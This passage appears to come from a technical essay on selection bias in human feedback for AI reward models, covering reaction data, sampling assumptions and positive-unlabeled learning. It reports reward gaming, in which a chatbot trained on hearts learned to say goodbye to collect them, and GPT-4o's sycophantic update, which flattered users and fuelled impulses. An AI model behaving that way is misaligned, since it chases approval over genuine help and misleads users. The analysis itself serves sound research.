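
| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
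| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 19 percent. At the higher weight, the chatbot sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

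Random assignment shows that the training caused the extra hearts, but not whether the replies got better or users just became more likely to react. The chatbot's goodbyes suggest the latter. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The chatbot apparently learned to get hearts by saying goodbye.

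The word "bye" can't explain much of the increase in hearts. If messages with "bye" were still twice as likely to get a heart, their rise from 0.72 to 2.8 percent of replies would add only about 2 percent to the number of hearts. The most visible change was a warmer, more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Warmth may be part of a good reply in such conversations, so some of the increase probably reflects a real preference.

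Refusals are a clearer case of low propensity. The heart-prediction model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier helped only marginally, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward.

Nie and colleagues found similar problems with thumbs-up reactions to Meta's AI characters. Users often didn't react to a clarifying question but did react to the concrete answer that followed, so the model trained on their reactions favored wordy answers over questions. This is a milder, real version of the earlier example in which users never label clarifying questions. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could predict reactions from the type of use instead of from the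 reply itself. The model also gave too much weight to users' mood in earlier turns.

For these reasons, and after another version of the chatbot had overfitted its reward model, they used the reactions only to help rank candidate answers for fine-tuning, not directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. ImplicitRM, Wang and colleagues' method for copied replies, is designed to correct for such differences in how readily users react.

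The people who volunteer feedback can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude and found that a growing share could undermine users' judgment, with a sharp rise around June 2025. One possible explanation is that as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users click thumbs-down to complain about them, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the rated sample. The researchers could not attribute the trend to any single cause.

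### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o's sycophancy

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was clearly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Automated test results generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but no test before release specifically tracked sycophancy.

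OpenAI was much less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that the new reward, changes to memory, fresher data and other changes may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also wrote that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. A training run without the thumbs data would have isolated its effect, but OpenAI reported no such run. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described thumbs data as a normal part of training. The new reward was therefore probably not the first use of such data.

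Thumb ratings may favor flattery because the users who leave them like it more than other users do, or because people in general like it. Experiments in which every participant gives a rating largely rule out the first explanation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9 percent higher in quality, both in hypothetical cases and in live conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), most people given a choice of response styles preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because of the quality of its advice.

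People don't always prefer sycophantic answers. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four versions of an assistant on everyday tasks. The ordinary version got the highest average satisfaction, 4.41, ahead of both sycophantic versions, while a deliberately objective version got 3.76. On these tasks, people seemed to dislike the objective style more than they wanted flattery.

A real but momentary preference for sycophantic answers is therefore enough to explain how thumbs data could reward them. The users who click thumbs may also have been more likely to favor such answers, but OpenAI did not compare them with other users. Its small trials also relied on thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the same momentary preference could have made the update look like an improvement.

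### Who asks, what they ask and what they prefer

Even accurate judgments can mislead a reward model when the people who judge the answers also wrote the prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialized questions than other people and prefer more technical answers. A hidden trait of the user, in this case expertise, then affects both the prompt and the preference, which statisticians call confounding.

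Suppose experts ask 90 percent of the specialized questions and prefer the technical answer 80 percent of the time, while other people prefer it 20 percent of the time. The technical answer wins 74 percent of comparisons on these questions. A reward model trained without information about who is asking will then score it higher for everyone, including a worried patient. Comparing answers in pairs doesn't remove this bias, because which answer people prefer depends on their expertise.

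Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the problem on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged answers to ordinary requests by helpfulness and answers to prompts designed to elicit harm by harmlessness. In a version of the dataset with added synthetic labels, every pair has a label for both criteria. The researchers trained reward models that were told which criterion to apply, and varied how often the criterion matched the type of prompt.

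When the type of prompt always matched the criterion for judging answers, as in the original data, all three model designs did well on new matched examples. On mismatched examples, such as judging the helpfulness of answers to a harmful request, accuracy fell to just below 55 percent, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatched examples. The design that discouraged the model from encoding the type of prompt did better than the others, especially when confounding was strong but not complete.

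The verdicts on each criterion stayed the same, so the drop came from which criterion people had applied to which prompts, not from biased judgment or a change of preference. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how common it is among real users. It used synthetic labels and told the models the criterion, whereas a real log seldom records what a user was trying to achieve.

Features of the answers can also be correlated. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar computed preferences from a fixed formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. When the two features had a correlation of 0.6 in the training data, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset, the reward model was 67.8 percent accurate on pairs with a similar correlation and 59.7 percent accurate on pairs with a negative one. The model could not learn how much each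 feature mattered because it had seen few truthful answers that ignored instructions and few false answers that followed them.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts and answers at random across a representative group of people. This breaks the link between what people ask and what they prefer, but annotators then have to judge answers to questions they didn't ask and may not fully understand.

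## What changes when examples are chosen to teach?

Teachers choose examples to explain something, so their choices themselves carry information. Annotators and users seldom choose answers for that purpose. A parent teaching the word "dog", for example, would normally point to several breeds. If the parent points only to three Dalmatians, the child has some reason to think the word means only Dalmatians. The strength of that reason depends on why the parent used those three dogs.

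### Weak and strong sampling

Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, set out the two standard assumptions. Under weak sampling, examples turn up regardless of the rule, and someone then checks whether they fit it. Under strong sampling, someone draws the examples from the set that fits the rule. In the simplest version every member of that set is equally likely, so if rule h admits |h| answers, the probability of n particular examples that all fit is

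1/|h|ⁿ.

Weak sampling gives the same probability under every rule that fits the examples.

Suppose a broad rule for good answers admits 100 answers and a narrow rule admits 20 of those. A curator supplies three examples, and all three fit the narrow rule. Under strong sampling, the probability of those examples is one in 8,000 if the curator is using the narrow rule and one in a million if the curator is using the broad one. This favors the narrow rule by 125 to 1, so a learner that began with even odds should now be 99.2 percent sure of it. Under weak sampling, the same examples would leave the odds even.

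Strong sampling is closely related to SCAR, since both assume the labeled examples are representative of everything good. Under that assumption, the absence of other kinds of good answers is evidence for the narrow rule, but the inference fails if the assumption is false. If the curator took those three examples only because they were at hand, in a folder that held only narrow-rule answers, they were just as likely to be chosen under the broad rule as under the narrow one. The odds should then be even rather than 125 to 1.

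In less extreme cases the curator can reach every good answer but picks the narrow kind k times as readily. Under the broad rule, the chance of drawing a particular narrow answer is then k/(20k + 80) instead of 1/100, and three exemplars favor the narrow rule by

(1 + 4/k)³ to 1.

This gives 125 when k is 1, but only 4.6 when k is 6, the labeling advantage that long answers had in the earlier example.

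Navarro and colleagues use beer to illustrate learning from examples that happened to be at hand. Someone's first four beers are two Victoria Bitters, a Tooheys New and a Coopers Pale Ale, all at 4.5 or 4.6 percent alcohol. Strong sampling would make it very likely that all beer is between 4 and 5 percent, but a Belgian Duvel is 8.5 percent. The sample is misleading because two of the four are the same beer, and all of them are Australian and often sold in similar places.

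Their model therefore lets each example be a genuine draw from the rule's set with probability θ and a weakly sampled one otherwise. If there are |X| possible answers in all, the probability of an example that fits rule h is

(1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h|.

With 200 possible answers, giving strong sampling a weight θ of one half lowers the ratio from 125 to 1 to about 49 to 1, and a θ of one tenth lowers it to about 5 to 1. In two experiments, most people generalized as if they assumed such a mixture, but they differed widely in how much weight they gave to strong sampling.

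Other experiments suggest that people apply the strong-sampling inference unevenly. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people favored the smaller set more often when told that sampling was strong, but not consistently. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) reuses 12 experiments by Lewis and Frank, in which adults learned a made-up word from one Dalmatian or from three. Overall, people interpreted the word much more narrowly after seeing three Dalmatians than after seeing one. But when they saw the three-example trials first, the effect vanished, or reversed if the examples appeared one after another.

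### Acting and teaching

A teacher does more than draw from the good set. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of teaching "even numbers". The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally likely as random draws, but the first would leave a learner thinking that the rule is "the number 2". They use a model in which the teacher picks examples d for rule h with probability proportional to

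P(learner infers h | d)^α,

where α controls how strongly the teacher favors the most informative examples.

If the learner in the earlier case expects a teacher of this kind, with α at 1, the odds for the narrow rule rise to 125², or 15,625 to 1. A teacher who meant the broad rule would almost never show three narrow answers, because they would mislead the learner. The same three exemplars can therefore support very different conclusions, depending on how the learner assumes they were chosen.

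| How the three exemplars came about | Odds for the narrow rule |
|---|---|
| They turned up anyway and fit the rule | 1 to 1 |
| Only narrow answers were at hand | 1 to 1 |
| The curator picked narrow answers six times as readily | 4.6 to 1 |
| Random draws from the good set | 125 to 1 |
| A teacher chose them | 15,625 to 1 |

Ho and colleagues tested whether people demonstrate a task differently when they teach. In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner, who would see their moves, did at the task. Reaching the goal already reveals it, but the teaching group still tended to take the path that ruled out the other goals earlier. On the two goals where the path could make a difference, the teaching group took that path in an average of 1.82 out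 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the other group.

The second experiment used tiles in three colors. Each color was either safe or carried a two-point penalty for stepping on it, so there were eight possible reward functions. Everyone knew which colors were safe and earned points for their own route, and the teaching group also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them. People who were only acting took efficient routes. Those who were teaching made detours across several safe colors and returned to already visited tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the others. Looping between two colors doesn't help reach the goal, but it shows a learner that both are safe.

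A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the true rewards better from the teaching routes, even though it assumes that the demonstrator is simply doing the task. This benefit of non-random selection probably depends on the learner inferring a reward. An imitation learner such as GAIL, which copies the demonstrated behavior, would be rewarded for looping too.

### Literal and pedagogic readings

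If teachers choose informative examples, a learner could benefit from assuming that its examples were chosen to teach. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when that assumption is wrong. In the paper's terms, a literal human pursues the objective without trying to teach, and a literal robot interprets the human's behavior as if this were so. A pedagogic human chooses behavior that will inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the human is doing this.

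In their example, a robot sees a person stay on the pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. A literal human would use the grass half the time if it were allowed, so a literal robot that started from even odds puts the chance that it is allowed at one third. A pedagogic human would have crossed the grass to show that it was allowed, so a pedagogic robot puts the chance at zero. If the person was just walking home, the pedagogic robot has made much the same mistake as the naive model by taking the absence of an example as proof that the behavior is bad.

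Milli and Dragan prove a ranking that holds in any game where human and robot share the same payoff U. With H for the human, R for the robot, and subscripts for pedagogic and literal,

U(H_ped, R_ped) ≥ U(H_ped, R_lit) ≥ U(H_lit, R_lit) ≥ U(H_lit, R_ped).

The first step holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human. The second assumes that a human who tries to teach a literal robot does at least as well as one who doesn't try. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. So mistaking a literal human for a pedagogic one is at least as bad as the reverse.

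The ranking covers final payoffs, not how much each mistake loses. Payoffs of 100, 60, 55 and 50 would satisfy it. A robot that read a teacher literally would then lose 40 points, while one that read a literal human as a teacher would lose only 5. If half of all people taught, the pedagogic robot would average 75 and the literal robot 57.5. The proof does, however, guarantee that the literal robot has the better worst case.

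The human data support literal reading more strongly. Milli and Dragan gave both robots the colored-tile routes and counted how often each one identified the right reward function. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were only acting than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The literal robot did slightly better even when people were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant. The pedagogic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so its problem with real people was that they differ from the model.

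Part of the explanation is that not everyone told to teach did so. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of the people who were only acting, but the pedagogic model was better for just 70.0 percent of those told to teach. When Milli and Dragan ran a simulation with 70 percent of people teaching, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent and the literal robot's barely changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

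Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people didn't help either. A model can predict behavior better and still be worse for inferring the goal behind it. Inference depends only on how an action's probability differs between goals, while prediction also improves when the model gets the frequency of common actions right, even if those actions are equally likely under every goal.

The grids were small, with eight possible answers, and the participants thought they were teaching another person. Even so, reading examples literally seems like the safer default when nobody recorded their purpose.

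### When the learner is wrong about the options

Both readings assume that the learner knows what else the person could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when the learner doesn't know this. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, an expensive one in flashy packaging and a cheap one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

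They model the person as picking option c from a set C with probability

exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where r is the reward, β is how reliably the person picks the better option, and the sum runs over every option in C. The robot applies the same formula with the set it *believes* the person had. An option that the person never had, or never noticed, corresponds to a behavior with zero propensity.

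Freedman and colleagues simulated demonstrations in four grids containing lava and a goal, with 24 runs for each kind of error. Regret here is the true reward the robot loses by assuming the wrong set instead of the right one, so negative regret means the error helped.

| Robot's error about the person's options | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
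| Adds some | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some | No | 0.228 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row because most errors were too small to change what the robot did. In the first two rows, the gains and losses cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets. If the robot loses by mistaking the first set for the second, it gains just as much by mistaking the second for the first. When both mistakes are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. These errors are therefore harmless only on average, and a designer whose errors all lean the same way can't count on the gains and losses cancelling.

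The last row has the worst results, with regret as high as 24.7 in one case. In one example, the person can demonstrate only two poor routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot leaves out the rejected route and assumes that several shorter routes with less lava were available. The chosen route is the worst of the options the robot considers, so the robot concludes that the person wants long routes and lava, when the person wants the opposite.

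The same thing could happen with language-model data. Suppose an annotator sees two padded drafts, of 900 and 1,000 words, and picks the shorter. If the developer keeps only that draft and later contrasts it with a pool of 200-word answers, the annotator will appear to prefer long answers. If the developer also keeps the rejected draft, the choice is evidence that the annotator prefers shorter ones.

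The worst cases occur only when the robot's assumed set omits an option the person rejected, so Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward a large assumed set. That makes a reversal less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the peanut example, the robot assumed a larger set than the shopper had, and its inference was still backwards, because the shopper had noticed only one pack and so had turned nothing down. A smaller, realistic error also did harm, with a regret of 0.666 when the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal and the robot didn't know this.

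### Language models as learners and teachers

*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models draw the strong-sampling inference. The models read that a computer program had produced numbers such as 2, 16 and 4, then answered whether it would also produce some other number. Between 1 and 100 there are 50 even numbers and 7 powers of two, so strong sampling favors "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 364 to 1. People lean strongly toward the smaller set as they see more examples.

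When simply asked, the five models, all from 2024 or earlier, mostly did not detect the coincidence in the examples. Llama-3-8B answered yes to 85 percent of the questions, compared with 24 percent for people. GPT-4o could identify the properties of individual numbers almost perfectly, so lack of knowledge wasn't the whole reason. Once the prompt listed the relevant properties of each number, GPT-4o's answers closely matched people's, but results for the other models were mixed. A developer who puts exemplars in a prompt may therefore do better to spell out the candidate rules than to rely on the model to detect the coincidence.

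Smaller models can still pick up a familiar concept from a few examples. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) gave base models of 1 to 7 billion parameters four random members of a category such as birds. The models then raised the probability of other members more than that of non-members. The researchers could largely predict the change in a model's internal representation by averaging the four words and applying one fixed set of weights that worked across categories. This suggests that the models had learned in advance which features usually matter, rather than working it out from each set. Neither study varied how the examples were chosen, so we don't know whether a model would give less weight to examples chosen only because they were available.

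When language models act as teachers, the pedagogic model fits them well. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) showed models a student's route through a network of rewards and had them reveal one link that the student might not know. Most models' choices best matched those of an ideal teacher that infers what the student is missing. Human teachers split into a stronger group that did this and a weaker group that relied on shortcuts, such as pointing to large rewards. Asking the teacher to mark links that the student probably didn't know improved people's later teaching but did not reliably improve the models'.

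When a developer has asked a model to teach, there may be more reason to interpret its examples as chosen for teaching than there is with a typical volunteer's examples. However, the prompt in this task explicitly asked for help for a student, and a model asked only for good answers may choose quite different examples.

### What to record about each exemplar

Most of these ambiguities come from facts that the curator knew at the time and nobody wrote down. A useful record would include

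- the options in front of the curator, including the rejected ones, since losing those can reverse the inferred preference;
- how the curator found the exemplar, whether by random draw, by search or because it was at hand, and from which source;
- which exemplars share a source or are near copies, so that three of them don't count as three independent draws;
- the instructions, and in particular whether the curator was trying to teach and what they believed about the learner;
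- for a teaching example, the wrong rule that it was meant to exclude.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that communicative demonstration depends on a shared understanding between actor and observer. A learner gets nothing extra from a detour unless they can recognize it as deliberate.

A list of the options on screen can still overstate what the curator considered, as with the unnoticed peanuts. Xing shows the same problem in pairwise comparisons. If annotators overlook an important difference, they choose each answer about half the time, just as they would if the answers were equally good. Choices alone can't separate reward, attention and default liking. In a dataset of perceptual comparisons, response times carried information that single choices lacked about how large the difference was, so logging how long each decision took may be worthwhile.

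A designer can also ask curators to choose examples the way the learner will assume they do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes this approach to comparisons, using interfaces meant to change how people express their preferences without changing what they want. Instructions alone may not be enough, though. In the colored-tile experiment, three in ten of the people told to teach behaved more like people who were just doing the task.

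## Can the data alone reveal the selection?

Many datasets come with no record of how the labeled examples were chosen, so the developer has only the behaviors and their labels. These are never enough to recover the selection, because even unlimited data would determine only the labeling probability s(x), which is the product of quality and propensity. Separating these factors requires an assumption or outside information.

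### Many explanations fit the same labels

In the example with 1,000 chatbot responses, users labeled 30 percent of the long ones and 7 percent of the short ones. The table gives three explanations of these rates.

| Explanation | Quality, long | Quality, short | Propensity, long | Propensity, short | Good responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 620 |
| Every unlabeled response is bad | 0.30 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 | 162 |
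| Quality and propensity swapped | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 300 |

All three explanations predict 120 labeled long responses and 42 labeled short ones, so they fit equally well, and even a log a thousand times as long wouldn't distinguish them. But short responses are better in the first explanation, and long ones are better in the other two. In 2022, Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues pointed out in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* that a method that only optimizes fit to the labels could return any explanation that fits equally well, including the one in which every unlabeled example is bad.

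Collecting the labeled positives separately from the unlabeled pool doesn't help, as *Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Liu, Yeh and colleagues, 2024) shows for two-sample data. If we correctly divide the unlabeled pool into good and bad behaviors, then move a random tenth of the good ones into the bad group, the class prior π falls by a tenth, but the pool as a whole and the labeled positives stay the same. This works for any fraction, so the data fit every smaller value of π as well as they fit the true one.

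### Bounds that need no further assumption

A propensity can't exceed 1, so quality can't be lower than the labeling probability:

s(x) ≤ y(x) ≤ 1.

Under the positive-unlabeled (PU) rule, only good behavior gets a label, so quality is between 0.30 and 1 for the long responses and between 0.07 and 1 for the short ones. Anywhere from 162 to all 1,000 responses could be good, and no narrower range is justified without more information.

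A developer who is confident that users label at least a share m of every kind of good response can lower the upper limit:

y(x) ≤ s(x)/m.

With m at 0.1, the quality of short responses is at most 0.70. The limit for long responses is still 1, because 0.30/0.1 is 3, which is above 1. At most 820 responses are therefore good, but either kind could still be the better one. To conclude that long responses are better, the developer would have to believe that m is above 0.23. That belief would be false here, because users labeled only a tenth of the good short responses.

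An upper limit on the propensity is more useful when labels are sparse. About 0.1 percent of Meta AI's replies get a heart, so under the basic bounds, the share of good replies could be anywhere from 0.1 to 100 percent. If users give hearts to at most 1 percent of good replies of any kind, at least 10 percent of all replies must be good.

Even an exact value of π doesn't determine whether long or short responses are better. If π is 0.62, the quality of long responses could be anywhere from 0.30 to 1. As it rises, the quality of short ones falls from 0.83 to 0.37, because every good response added to one group has to come out of the other.

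### Two routes to a unique propensity

PU researchers usually make one of four assumptions about how good and bad behavior differ. Gerych and colleagues examined whether the data could determine the propensity under each assumption.

- Local certainty: the features settle whether a behavior is good, so y(x) is always 0 or 1.
- Positive subdomain: everything is good in some region that a few feature values define, such as all answers of a certain type.
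- Positive function: everything is good in some region, which may have any shape.
- Irreducibility: the distribution of bad behavior is not itself a mixture that contains the distribution of good behavior.

Gerych and colleagues prove that the last three leave the propensity undetermined if it can be any positive function. A region where everything is good reveals the propensity inside that region, since e(x) equals s(x) there. Under SCAR, this would be enough to determine the propensity everywhere, because it is constant. Without SCAR, the region gives no information about the propensity outside it.

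#### Local certainty

Local certainty works because it makes every region either all good or all bad. The naive model's output equals the propensity where behavior is good, since y(x) is 1 there, and is 0 where behavior is bad. Any kind of behavior that gets a label must therefore be good.

Gerych and colleagues justify the assumption with photographs, in which an object is either present or not. Some alignment data are nearly as clear-cut, such as programs with a fixed set of tests or videos that show whether a robot put the cup in the sink. The assumption is much less plausible for advice, jokes or summaries, because the same text can satisfy one reader and disappoint another. In the length example, the assumption would imply that all 1,000 responses are good, since some responses of each length have labels.

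It also requires the learner to distinguish a labeling probability of zero from a very small one, which is hard when labels are as sparse as hearts.

#### Propensity proportional to quality

The second route assumes that e(x) = k · y(x) for some constant k, and that some region contains only good behavior. Then s(x) = k · y(x)², and k is the highest labeling probability in the data, so

y(x) = √(s(x)/k).

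In the example, k would be 0.30, which gives long responses a quality of 1 and short ones a quality of 0.48. Both numbers are wrong. Their order is also wrong, because this correction keeps the naive ranking.

The assumption might be reasonable for one annotator who flags the clearest successes among similar answers, but not for user reactions, because it implies that an appropriate refusal is as likely to be labeled as an equally good concrete answer.

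Gerych and colleagues also show that a weaker assumption, that labeling preserves the order of behaviors, isn't enough. For any whole number N above 1, the pair

y(x) = s(x)^(1/N), e(x) = s(x)^((N−1)/N)

has the right product and keeps the order. With N at 2, the qualities in the example are 0.55 and 0.26, and 38 percent of responses are good. With N at 10, the qualities are 0.89 and 0.77, and 81 percent are good.

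#### How well the routes work

Gerych and colleagues tested both methods on several datasets, including Yelp reviews, after removing labels themselves. In one test on the reviews, they gave different groups of positives random propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. The local-certainty method's estimates were off by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.25 for a method that assumed a constant propensity. When they made the propensity proportional to quality, the method built for that case was off by 0.04.

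An average error of 0.15 is small for a propensity of 0.9 but larger than the propensity of the short responses in the example. Choosing the wrong route can also greatly increase the error rate. On census records with overlapping classes and a proportional propensity, a classifier based on local certainty misclassified 75 percent of the examples, while one based on proportionality misclassified 25 percent. On bank data with random propensities, local certainty did better, misclassifying 6 percent compared with 22 percent for proportionality. A developer with only PU data has no direct way to check which situation applies.

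### When quality and propensity trade places

Another approach is to assume a shape for both functions. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, use logistic functions:

y(x) = σ(β₀ + β · x), e(x) = σ(γ₀ + γ · x),

where β and γ contain one weight for each feature. They prove that only one pair of such functions can produce a given s(x), up to swapping the two. A developer could recover both curves exactly and still not know which is quality and which is propensity, because the order of the factors doesn't change their product.

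The theorem covers features that can take any numerical value. If the only feature is whether a response is long or short, there are two labeling probabilities and four unknown weights, so the logistic assumption rules out nothing. The assumption is much more restrictive when length is measured in words, but the answer then depends on the curves' exact shape. In simulations by Furmańczyk and colleagues, the methods they compared did about as well when the true quality curve was not logistic, so a wrong shape may not always matter much.

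To choose between the two versions, they assume that the weights for quality are larger in total than those for propensity. For chatbot responses, the reverse could easily be true. In the length example, propensity varies by a factor of six and quality by a factor of only 1.4.

#### Swapping in practice

*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (Weng and Engelhard, 2026) reports the swap in simulated medical records. Half of the 4,000 simulated patients had a disease, and half of those were diagnosed before the records ended. Two features affected who had the disease, and two others affected how soon they were diagnosed. Weng and Engelhard fitted quality and propensity together and used AUC to measure how well the predicted quality ranked the patients.

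| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ignoring selection | 0.81 |
| Fitting both functions with all four features | 0.57 |
| Same, told which features affect the propensity | 0.90 |
| Training on the true disease status | 0.90 |

Modeling the selection without breaking the tie was worse than ignoring the selection. The propensity model had learned to predict who had the disease instead. Weng and Engelhard think this happens because the propensity model learns directly from the labels and quickly picks up the easiest pattern, which leaves the quality model with whatever remains. Results for the version with all four features were also erratic, with an average AUC that ranged from 0.24, far worse than chance, to 0.90 across the simulated settings.

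#### Knowledge that breaks the tie

The simulation shows the value of knowing which features affect only the labeling. In a chat log, one such feature might be whether the app displayed the heart button prominently. Length wouldn't qualify, because it can affect both quality and labeling. Liu and colleagues object that developers generally don't know which features qualify, or whether any do.

The scale also remains undetermined when one set of features affects only quality and another affects only the propensity. Halving every quality and doubling every propensity gives the same product, provided that no doubled propensity exceeds 1. AUC measures only the ranking, so the score of 0.90 doesn't show that the predicted probabilities were right.

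An upper limit on the propensity can rule out a swap. If users label fewer than half of the good replies of every kind, and some kind is good more than half of the time, the swapped version breaks the limit because its propensity for that kind is more than half. The limit is safe to assume for hearts, but not for a curated set that keeps most good answers.

Bekker and Davis give a condition that also fixes the scale. The developer must know which features drive the propensity, and every group defined by those features must contain some recognizable kind of behavior that is always good. In the length example, suppose some responses contain code that passes a reliable test, and passing doesn't itself make users more likely to label a good response. Users would label 60 percent of the long passing responses and 10 percent of the short ones. Dividing 0.30 by 0.6 and 0.07 by 0.1 gives the true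 qualities, 0.50 and 0.70.

Weng and Engelhard found that the timing of diagnoses can also separate the two functions. In the same simulation, a model that used diagnosis times reached an AUC of 0.89 without knowing which features affected the propensity. But timing works reliably only if the records continue until new diagnoses stop, so that everyone still undiagnosed is healthy. That might hold for code patches if maintainers eventually merge every good one, but it doesn't hold for hearts, because most good replies never get one.

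In the two-sample setting, the data may not show which unlabeled behaviors are good and which are bad. Liu and colleagues assume that the unlabeled good behaviors and the bad ones each have a log density ratio to the labeled positives that is linear in the features. The model then has two solutions that fit equally well, with the good and bad groups swapped and π replaced by 1 − π. They suggest assuming that π is below one half. That makes sense for rare diseases, but it would pick the wrong solution for a chatbot whose replies are mostly good.

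### A test for random selection

A developer may only want to know whether SCAR holds, which seems easier than estimating the propensity. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) presents a test for this. Under SCAR, labeled good behaviors have the same feature distribution as all good behaviors, so the test checks for a difference between the two.

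1. Train a naive model and rank the unlabeled examples by its score.
2. Estimate the label frequency c by dividing the labeled share of the data by π, which the developer must supply.
3. Estimate the set of all positives. It consists of the labeled positives and enough top-ranked unlabeled examples to bring the total to nπ, where n is the size of the dataset.
4. Measure how much the features of the labeled positives differ from those of the estimated set.
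5. Simulate SCAR by giving each member of the estimated set a label with probability c, and measure the difference again. Repeat this 300 times.
6. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of simulated differences at least as large as the real one. Reject SCAR if it is below 0.05.

Teisseyre and colleagues tried four measures of difference and recommend the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between a feature's two cumulative distributions. The test adds up these gaps across all features.

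They removed labels from seven datasets and ran the test on each. To violate SCAR, they made the propensity a logistic function of one feature. Raising that feature by one unit multiplied the odds of a label by 2.7 in the milder version and by 7.4 in the stronger one. The table shows how often the test rejected SCAR.

| Dataset | SCAR true (false alarms) | Milder selection | Stronger selection |
|---|---|---|---|
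| Breast | 0% | 24% | 74% |
| Wdbc | 0% | 91% | 100% |
| Banknote | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Segment | 4% | 40% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 41% | 57% |
| USPS | 2% | 87% | 94% |
| Fashion | 2% | 99% | 100% |

The false alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5 percent, but the detection rate varied widely. The test also detected selection poorly when the propensity rose with quality. In the milder version of this selection, it rejected SCAR in 6 percent of runs on Segment and 5 percent on CIFAR-10, about as often as when SCAR was true. Failing to detect this kind of selection does little harm to a ranking.

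#### Why passing is weak evidence

The test compares the labeled positives with an estimated set of positives that the selection may already have distorted. Teisseyre and colleagues prove that the naive ranking puts the most likely positives first if SCAR holds. If it doesn't, the top-ranked examples may be the ones that most resemble the labeled positives, which would hide part of the bias.

In the length example, the naive model ranks long responses first. With the correct π of 0.62, the estimated set contains 620 responses, including all 400 long ones and 220 short ones, so 65 percent are long. Among the labeled positives, 74 percent are long, so the test would find a gap of 10 points. The real gap is 42 points, because only 32 percent of the good responses are long. With 1,000 responses, a 10-point gap is about three standard errors, so the test would probably reject SCAR. With 300 responses,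 it would miss the bias more often than not.

An error in π can hide the bias completely. If the developer believed π was 0.54, the estimated set would contain 400 long and 140 short responses. Long responses would make up 74 percent of it, the same share as among the labeled positives, so the test would find no difference despite the sixfold labeling advantage of long responses.

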